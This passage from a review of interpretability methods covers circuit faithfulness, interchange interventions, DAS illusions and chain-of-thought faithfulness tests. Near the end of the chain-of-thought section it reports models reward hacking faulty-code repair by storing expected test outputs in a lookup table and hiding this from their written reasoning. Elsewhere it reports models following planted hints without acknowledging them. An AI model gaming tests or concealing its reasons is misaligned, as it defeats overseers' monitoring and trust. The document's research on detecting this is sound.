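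The study demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from code, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the resampled value carries the same position information.

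Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network because they used resampling, while the list of correct edges assumed zero ablation. When the study compared their results with the edges that resampling requires, all three had recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score of 87% is therefore informative only with a description of the test.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

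To test an algorithm, a researcher needs a base input, a source input, and a claim about where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher runs the model on the base input but replaces the stored value with its value from the source input. The same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs where the model gives that answer:

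IIA = (pairs where the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs)

One algorithm for the indirect-object task has a single variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second, and outputs the name in the other position. In the base input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the repeated name comes second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". The source input has "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John", so the repeated name comes first. If the source's value replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs the second name in the base input, "John". A successful swap therefore makes the model give an answer that would normally be wrong.

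Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs, and the algorithm predicts a changed answer for 60 of them and the same answer for 40. If the model changes its answer as predicted on 45 of the 60 and keeps it on 36 of the 40, the IIA is 81%. If the model normally answers correctly, a swap that had no effect would still score 40% on this test, but 0% on a test where every answer should change. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should change.

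Benchmarks have since standardized some of this. *MIB*, a 2025 mechanistic interpretability benchmark, tests methods on fixed tasks with candidate algorithms. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that it generally ranks methods by how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's after a swap. On the indirect-object task, it uses the squared distance between the model's logits and those the algorithm predicts, which penalizes effects that are too large as well as those that are too small. MIB also reports results for patching the whole activation, which is an important comparison.

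### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Even with a fixed task and score, the researcher has to decide whether to look for a value stored in neurons, along directions or in some more complicated form. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers, then applies the inverse to turn the list back into an activation. If the map leaves the activation unchanged, the test can only find values stored in neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally learns a rotation, so it can also find values stored along directions.

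Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
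3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

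Roughly, the second assumption lets a map identify the input from the activation and look up the value the algorithm would calculate for it. The third means there is always an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, so the map can send the swapped list there. The network never has to calculate the algorithm's variable, because the map can do it.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured IIA on held-out examples. Their main network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or neither, as opposed to only one. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, IIA fell substantially at the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect at every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map achieved an IIA above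 80% even when the network had random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned it. But a non-linear map achieved 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size, and it also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller trained models, though less accurately. The map must have supplied the ability that these networks lacked. The theorem doesn't cover them, because they violate its fifth assumption.

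The theorem covers any algorithm, but a particular map may still fail to fit one. For an algorithm that just stores the first vector, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map in these experiments. Sutter and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that their non-linear map was too small, since the network does seem to retain the vector.

### What restricting the map assumes

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply if the map must be linear, and their experiments show that a linear test can be informative. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, and even before it began. A linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained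 model.

However, this reply assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear form. If it doesn't, a linear map can miss a variable that the model uses. For example, when IIA fell at the third layer of the vector-matching network, the network might have been storing the variable in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map might have been calculating the variable itself, and IIA is the same in both cases. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

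Some remedies for overly flexible probes also help here. A researcher can report IIA at several levels of map complexity and repeat the test on a network with random weights. In Pythia, the map needed for near-perfect IIA became simpler as training progressed, which is better evidence of learning than a single score from a complex map.

### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

A linear map can also mislead. In the three-unit network, a direction that combined a disconnected unit with a dormant one passed the same patching test as the unit that carried the signal. Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to learn two directions for the position of the repeated name, both at the last token in layer 8. One was in the MLP layer and the other was in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read and add to.

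The problem is likely to occur in the MLP layer. This layer lies between the heads that write the position signal and the name movers that read it, but the original study of the circuit found that the layer made no significant contribution. It has 3,072 neurons and a 768-dimensional output, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output.

Every patch came from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. Makelov and colleagues measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At a reduction of 100%, the model gives both names the same logit, and above 100% it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

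| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

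Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared without its "ignored part", the part that doesn't change the layer's output. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes everything the learned direction contains, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching the direction had activated a normally dormant pathway. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with an even larger effect.

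The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but a successful patch alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

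They found a stronger version of the MLP result in GPT-2 XL's factual recall. Patching a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

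### Are these effects illusions?

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". An activation varies with the input, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid directions that don't affect the next layer. A good representation can therefore have a large component in those directions. They regard a dormant pathway as a fact about how the network works, and think interpretability methods should be able to find it.

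They illustrate this with the three-unit network, where they calculate that even *h*₃ loses 80% of its effect when its ignored part is removed. This example is weaker than it looks because the loss comes entirely from not rescaling the remaining direction to a length of 1, a step that Makelov and colleagues include. The general argument about geometry still holds, so a large ignored part is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that a direction is spurious.

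Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that the reduction in logit difference can be large even when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.

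Makelov and colleagues reasonably defend their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently shifts half the logit difference matters even if it never changes the answer alone. For the MLP direction, the choice of measure makes little practical difference, because both groups conclude that the direction isn't good evidence that the MLP layer carries the position signal. One group considers the effect illusory, and the other considers it too small.

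A more serious weakness of the factual recall experiment is that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way only has to match a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on new ones.

Their own experiments show that DAS can give sensible results when researchers use it this way. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the IIA for name position was about 11% at the layer's input, 48% in the output of its attention heads, and 69% at the end of the layer. The IIA stayed near zero at the MLP's input and output. This agrees with the original circuit, in which attention heads write the position signal.

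Comparing with the whole component avoids much of the argument about ignored parts. If patching the entire MLP activation doesn't move the answer towards the other name, then neither does the layer's normal response to the change of names. If patching one direction inside the layer still has a large effect, that effect is evidence of what the layer could do rather than what it does on these inputs.

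### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction also had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole activation (123.6%). To find out how common this is and why it happens, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 90 tasks. They started with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input because nothing else affects the answer.

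DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. Trained this way, a single direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. For a typical task, its effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then started from the same initial directions but changed the loss to penalize any difference from the effect of changing the input. The trained directions typically came within 3% of that effect. The model and tasks were the same, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

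The geometry explains how a part can exceed the whole. Let θ be the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output responds to. If all pairs of inputs share that direction, the largest effect that patching one direction can have, relative to patching everything, is approximately:

maximum / whole = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1 at 0 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. The median angle in the experiments was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of 3.3. At that angle, most of the change in the activation is in directions that don't affect the output. A direction between the two can convert some of this change into movement that does affect the output, so an objective that rewards larger effects will favor it.

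Another possible explanation is that the whole activation contains a second feature that opposes the first. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS still had a larger effect than the whole activation in all 84 cases.

At 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same token and layer. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

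In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processes a short film review, and the changed input replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. At "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole activation has 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching the DAS direction has 86%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the DAS patch with the later attention patterns held fixed, and its effect fell to 9%. The DAS patch had made later parts of the model attend more to the word, which the normal change in the activation doesn't do.

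On CausalGym, which ranks methods by the size of their effect, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that this lead is excess effect, not evidence that DAS has found a better location. The excess can be invisible in IIA, which measures how often the model gives the predicted answer, not how far the logits move. If patching the whole activation already produces every predicted answer, a direction with three times the effect cannot score higher.

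Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore don't count the excess as additional evidence about that place in the network. If only the learned direction has an effect, the result isn't evidence that the network uses that place. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had an excess and still passed Makelov and colleagues' other tests. The comparison with the whole activation can also miss a spurious direction whose effect is the right size, because it measures only the size of the effect.

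### Features that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that can arise without a dormant direction. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The model's behavior stays exactly the same. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number would make it look as if the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

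An ordinary rotation may produce an effect too small to notice. If the gender neuron differs by 2 between "man" and "woman", patching along the halfway direction moves the activation by 1 along the verb direction, but changing the verb might take a movement of 10. A more general linear map can stretch the difference to the required size. The paper proves that some invertible linear map will succeed whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another direction steers the output, and each group is compact enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

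The researchers then found such features in real models. They used a rotation followed by a general linear map on only two coordinates, which is barely more flexible than ordinary DAS. In Pythia-1B, this method produced a feature through which the subject's gender strongly influenced verb number. Nobody would propose this as an account of English grammar, but it shows that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough to rule out false accounts.

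Their second example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. MIB includes the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. A researcher can test this by replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, with the value from 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should fall to 81. Rotations had failed to reveal a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map revealed a feature that controlled the answer as predicted.

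The researchers inspected the two-dimensional plane that the map had selected. Normal activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the perpendicular one. For a real feature, the agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions weren't perpendicular, and normal activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

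They also ablated the carry plane, which lowered Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The feature can change the answer, but the model adds almost as well without it. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof, because other components can sometimes compensate for an ablation.

Patching the whole activation should expose the gender feature, because replacing "man" with "woman" leaves the subject singular and the correct verb unchanged. It would be less informative for the carry test, because patching from 18 + 11 can bring over the entire sum, so the answer could become 29 instead of 81. Tanyel and Ayvaz note the same limitation for benchmarks whose input pairs differ in several respects. The shape of the plane and the ablation are better evidence about the carry feature. Both count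 against this particular feature, but Llama might still store a carry value in a non-linear form.

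## Faithfulness of a model's written reasoning

Researchers came up with the carry algorithm and then looked for it in Llama, but a language model can also write its own account of what it did. A model asked to add 27 and 64 might write "7 plus 4 is 11, so carry the 1" before answering 91. This text is called a chain of thought, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. The model may have reached 91 in some other way. This is a different question from whether a circuit is faithful, because here the model wrote the account.

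### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. For example, developers can train a system to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who relies on it when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

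Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't assess faithfulness by rating explanations, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need an explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when it was right, but the highlighting wouldn't show how the model reached its answers.

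They also want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts this graded view.

### The hint test

Nobody has a complete record of a model's reasons to compare with its chain of thought. The hint test gets around this by planting one reason. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions:

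1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say B, and ask again with a hint that points to B. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. Others claim that the model chose B in an earlier conversation, or that an automatic grader expects B.
3. Keep the case only if the model changed its answer to B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

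faithfulness rate = (influenced cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced cases)

The third step gives researchers evidence about a cause of the answer, and they couldn't get this evidence from reading the text. The evidence is imperfect, since Young asked each version of a question only once. A model that is unsure about a hard question might change its answer after any change to the prompt, and would sometimes choose B by chance.

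The rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Suppose one model follows 10% of hints and acknowledges half of those, while another follows 60% and acknowledges 80% of those. The second has the higher faithfulness rate, but it follows 12% of all hints without acknowledging them, compared with 5% for the first. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often models follow hints and how often they acknowledge doing so, for 15 models. The hints were about a user's preferences, and a chain of thought counted as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the hint came from a tool's output than when the same text was in the user's message.

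### Three classifiers, 10,276 cases

Most of the disagreement about faithfulness rates concerns the fourth step. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases:

- **Keyword search** looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
- **The pipeline** starts with the keyword search and passes every case without a match to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. It gave 82.6%.
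- **The Sonnet judge** is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that decides every case. It gave 69.7%.

The keyword figure is the least certain, because the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Influenced cases | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Rank, pipeline | Rank, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
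| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first for faithfulness according to the pipeline but seventh according to Sonnet. Across all 12 models, the two rankings correlate at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Chen, Benton and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The classifier may explain the difference, but Young's hints were also more explicit, and the version of the model may have changed.

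Young argues that the classifiers' results differ because they measure different properties, not because of measurement error. The best evidence comes from the professor hint, where the pipeline accepted 97.3% of cases and Sonnet 53.9%. The pipeline alone accepted 883 cases and Sonnet alone accepted two, a split too lopsided to come from random mistakes. In a typical disputed case, the model notes the professor's suggestion, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this because the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet rejects it because the text doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer.

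This is convincing for the professor hint, but it can't explain every disagreement. In 722 cases, about a quarter of all disagreements between the pipeline and Sonnet, the keyword search found nothing and the panel voted no, but Sonnet accepted the case. The panel and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", so these language models gave different answers to the same question. Young cut the text to 4,000 characters for the panel, which may account for some of these cases.

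Judges also make ordinary mistakes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared their judge's verdicts with their own hand labels. The two agreed 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts the judge accepted acknowledged the hint, and the judge accepted only 31% of all the texts that acknowledged it. Young had no human labels, so could not distinguish this kind of error from a difference in the construct being measured.

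Even an accurate judge would only identify what the text presents as a reason, which may differ from what changed the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each reasoning step by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its chain of thought and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, one step raised this rate from about 52% to 94%, but it read much like another step that made no difference. Language models that saw only the text were poor at identifying the important steps. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that judgements based on the text measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

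A developer who wants to know when outside suggestions reach a model can reasonably count how often its written reasoning mentions them. But if the goal is for the model to report its reasons honestly, it fails when it mentions a suggestion in passing and then presents its analysis as independent.

### Hints that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model might leave out the professor but still write an argument for B that helps to produce the answer. They tested this by combining questions and chains of thought from different runs, using only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. They split the hint's influence into two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

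- **Direct effect:** the change when they add the hint to the question but keep the original chain of thought.
- **Indirect effect:** the change when they keep the original question but substitute the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three of their main models on all three sets of questions. These texts were therefore not just rationalizations of an answer the model had already reached. But a reader still wouldn't learn about the professor from them, so the result offers little reassurance to someone who monitors chains of thought for outside influence.

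Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that one model had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. They regard the increase in this probability with more attempts as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete. However, a model that acknowledged the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. They reply that the probability barely rose for some other hints, but it would also barely rise if the model almost never acknowledged those hints.

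### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure faithfulness without planting a hint. They divide a response into the prompt *P*, the chain of thought *C* and the answer *A*, and ask whether the information that determines *A* passes through *C* or goes straight from *P* to *A*. They require three properties:

| Property | Requirement | Measures | Better |
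|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | *C* determines *A* | Entropy of *A* given *C*, according to a separate model | Lower |
| Completeness | Given *C*, *P* adds almost no information about *A* | KL-DE, Grad-DE | Lower |
| Necessity | Changing *C* changes *A* | KL-Nec, Grad-Nec | Higher |

The KL measures compare the model's normal answer probabilities with those it gives when the researchers block the answer's direct access to the prompt or to the chain of thought:

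KL-DE = KL( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*) )

KL-Nec = KL( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Suppose there are two options and the model normally gives B a probability of 0.9. If removing the prompt lowers this to 0.5 and removing the chain of thought leaves it at 0.9, KL-DE is 0.37 and KL-Nec is 0. The model is then taking its answer from the prompt rather than from its chain of thought.

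The gradient measures use the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each token. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the chain of thought's share.

None of the three properties requires the model to mention a hint. The professor's suggestion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B without mentioning the suggestion, and the model might then answer B because of that argument. The text can be sufficient, complete and necessary in this sense, but it would still fail the hint test.

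Jia and colleagues nevertheless validated their measures against a hint test. They used difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and four language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy measure and both gradient measures. On KL-Nec, contrary to the hint test, Qwen scored as significantly less faithful because blocking the chain of thought changed its answers less.

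Jia and colleagues attribute the inverted result to a bias in KL-Nec. It may instead arise because acknowledging a hint and needing the chain of thought are different properties. The hint supplies an answer, so a model could acknowledge it and still give the same answer without its reasoning. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge moral conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one. Even the steps that mentioned the hint often made no difference.

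The validation is weak evidence for the other measures too. It compares only two models, so a useless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly, however many questions the researchers used. The two gradient measures are shares of the same total, so their agreement adds little evidence. They are also sums over tokens, which could favor a model that writes longer chains of thought.

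Jia and colleagues also trained models to repair faulty code, and the models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed this trick. It did so far more often after training with a method that lets only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. The entropy measure and Grad-DE also improved. The models still cheated, but a monitor could have caught them by reading the chain of thought.

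### Two percentages called faithfulness

Some researchers study written reasoning by looking inside the model, which gives "faithfulness" further meanings. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found that models doing controlled arithmetic tasks had not worked out the answer when they finished reading the question, and computed intermediate results as they wrote. Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched SAE latents from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. They present the resulting change in the answer's probability as evidence about "CoT faithfulness", although it measures neither acknowledgement nor a circuit's performance.

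The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, and Sonnet judged that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 84.9% of influenced cases. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a ratio of two effect sizes and the second is a share of texts. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 348%, but an acknowledgement rate cannot exceed 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy is also a share of cases, but it counts correct predictions about swapped activations.

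A model gets full credit on the hint test if it writes "the professor believes it is B, so I will choose B", even though that sentence contains no information about which attention heads or layers carried B to the output. GPT-OSS-120B's 84.9% therefore doesn't show that its chains of thought reveal most of its computation.

The 87% does not measure how often GPT-2 Small could correctly explain why it chose "Mary", because the circuit test involves no explanation. The circuit's score for choosing the name could be the same even if the model followed every answer with "because Mary likes flowers".

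## Which measurement supports which claim

A researcher with a good score still has to decide which claim it supports. The causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues use helps with this. It rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals.

### The ladder applied to refusal

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows the intervention has an effect on the tested prompts. The model may still have other ways to refuse, and the intervention may fail on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim is about a single run, for example that the model complied with this request but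 would have refused if its activations had been changed in a certain way.

The table places the measurements on the ladder. The hint test is not in Joshi and colleagues' classification, but it counts as an intervention because it changes the prompt.

| Measurement | Rung | A high value supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Association | The description "refusals" predicts when the latent is active | The latent affects refusals |
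| Probe accuracy | Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model uses this information to refuse |
| Steering success | Intervention | Adding this vector makes the model refuse these prompts more often | The model normally refuses by means of this direction |
| Circuit ablation | Intervention | Removing these components changes refusals on these prompts | These components are the only mechanism |
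| Interchange accuracy | Intervention | Swapping this value has the effect the algorithm predicts | No other algorithm would fit as well |
| Hint test | Intervention | Models often mention a hint that changed their answers | The written reasoning reports the other causes of the answer |

None of these measurements supports counterfactual claims, the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues say that answering this takes three steps: infer any unrecorded factors that shaped the original run, swap the activation, and recompute the output with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the swap.

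This seems too strict for a language model. The weights are fixed, and a researcher can also fix the random numbers that select each token. No unrecorded factors then remain, so rerunning the prompt with the swap gives the exact answer. Claims about concepts are still difficult. To work out what the model would have written if it had not been trying to deceive, a researcher has to know which activations correspond to not trying to deceive, and patching does not identify them.

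Papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared each method's rung on the ladder with the rung its claim implied, and found the wording too strong for 53.5% of 185 claims. This figure is uncertain because language models did most of the classification. When seven models classified the claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study measured only wording, and a finding can be correct even if the paper overstates it.

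Researchers have not agreed on what words like "encodes" mean. The study's coding rules place "the model encodes X" on the top rung, while the checklist at the end of the same paper places "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. A researcher who followed the checklist could write a sentence that is two rungs too strong under the coding rules. It is safer to avoid "encodes" and describe the result, for example by saying that a linear probe can read X from layer 12.

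### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Researchers often claim that components are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Barez and colleagues define a score for each property. Let *S* be a set of components and *M* a measure of performance, averaged over prompts.

necessity = 1 − (*M* with *S* ablated) / (*M* of the full model)

sufficiency = (*M* with everything except *S* ablated) / (*M* of the full model)

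If *M* is the logit difference, sufficiency is the same ratio as the logit difference recovered by a circuit.

A backup component can make both scores misleading. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is *y* = *P* + *Q*. *P* is normally 4, and *Q* = max(0, 3.6 − *P*), so *Q* contributes only when *P* falls below 3.6.

| Ablated (set to zero) | *P* | *Q* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
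| *P* | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| *Q* | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The necessity score of *P* is 1 − 3.6/4 = 0.10, although *P* produces all the output in a normal run. The sufficiency score of *Q* is 3.6/4 = 0.90, although *Q* normally contributes nothing. The scores correctly show that the model can produce most of its output without *P* and that *Q* can nearly replace *P*. They mislead only if a researcher concludes that the model normally doesn't use *P* or does use *Q*. To find out which part the model normally uses, the researcher can ablate *P* while holding *Q* at its normal value of 0. The output then falls to 0.

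Barez and colleagues note that many behaviors depend on several redundant pathways, which makes strict necessity hard to establish. Ablating suspected backups together helps, and in this example the pair has a necessity score of 1.

The formulas also don't account for the accuracy a model could achieve by guessing. Suppose a model answers every question in a true/false test correctly, and ablating all of its components reduces accuracy to 50%. The whole model then has a necessity score of only 0.5, and an empty set of components has a sufficiency score of 0.5. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random components of the same size, which would reveal the problem.

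Both scores are averages, so they belong on the intervention rung. A necessity score of 0.5 could mean that every prompt loses half its performance, or that half the prompts lose all of it. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" only for claims about a specific input, and an average cannot establish such claims.

### Auditing "the model's deception feature"

Suppose a report claims, "We found the model's deception feature." The feature is an SAE latent that a language model described as "deceptive statements". The report gives three results. The description has a detection score of 0.90. A linear probe at the same layer separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98. Steering the model by adding the latent's decoder column to the activations made it give more false answers.

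The explanation score of 0.90 supports the claim that the description predicts the latent's activity on texts like those in the test set. However, the latent might respond to words about deception, such as "lied" and "secret", rather than to deceptive statements. An honest account of a fraud trial can contain these words, and a false "Yes, I ran the tests" contains none of them. If the test set has no such cases, the descriptions "deceptive statements" and "words about deception" would score equally well.

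*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives a similar example about translation into Spanish. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on all of them could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be choosing the grammatical gender from the profession, which would be a bias, but not if it represents "male". Only texts that contain one concept without the other can show which it represents. For the invented report, the test is to measure the latent on honest texts that are full of words about deception and on deceptive texts that contain none. If the latent's activity follows the deception rather than the words, the vocabulary explanation is wrong.

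The probe's AUROC of 0.98 supports the claim that a probe can distinguish lies from honest answers using this layer's activations, on data like these. It doesn't measure how well the latent distinguishes them, because the probe can combine every number in the activation.

Researchers often obtain lies by asking a model to play a dishonest character, so the probe may be detecting the role-play. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary and negative sentiment as features that can trigger a deception probe. They tested two published probes on honest texts that kept such features, so any alarm was false. Researchers could run the same test here by keeping the probe and its threshold fixed, applying it to honest answers from the same dishonest characters, and counting the false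 alarms.

That test depends on correct labels, which are harder to get for deception than for sentiment. DeceptionBench's creators report 97.1% agreement with human judges, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the benchmark's scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

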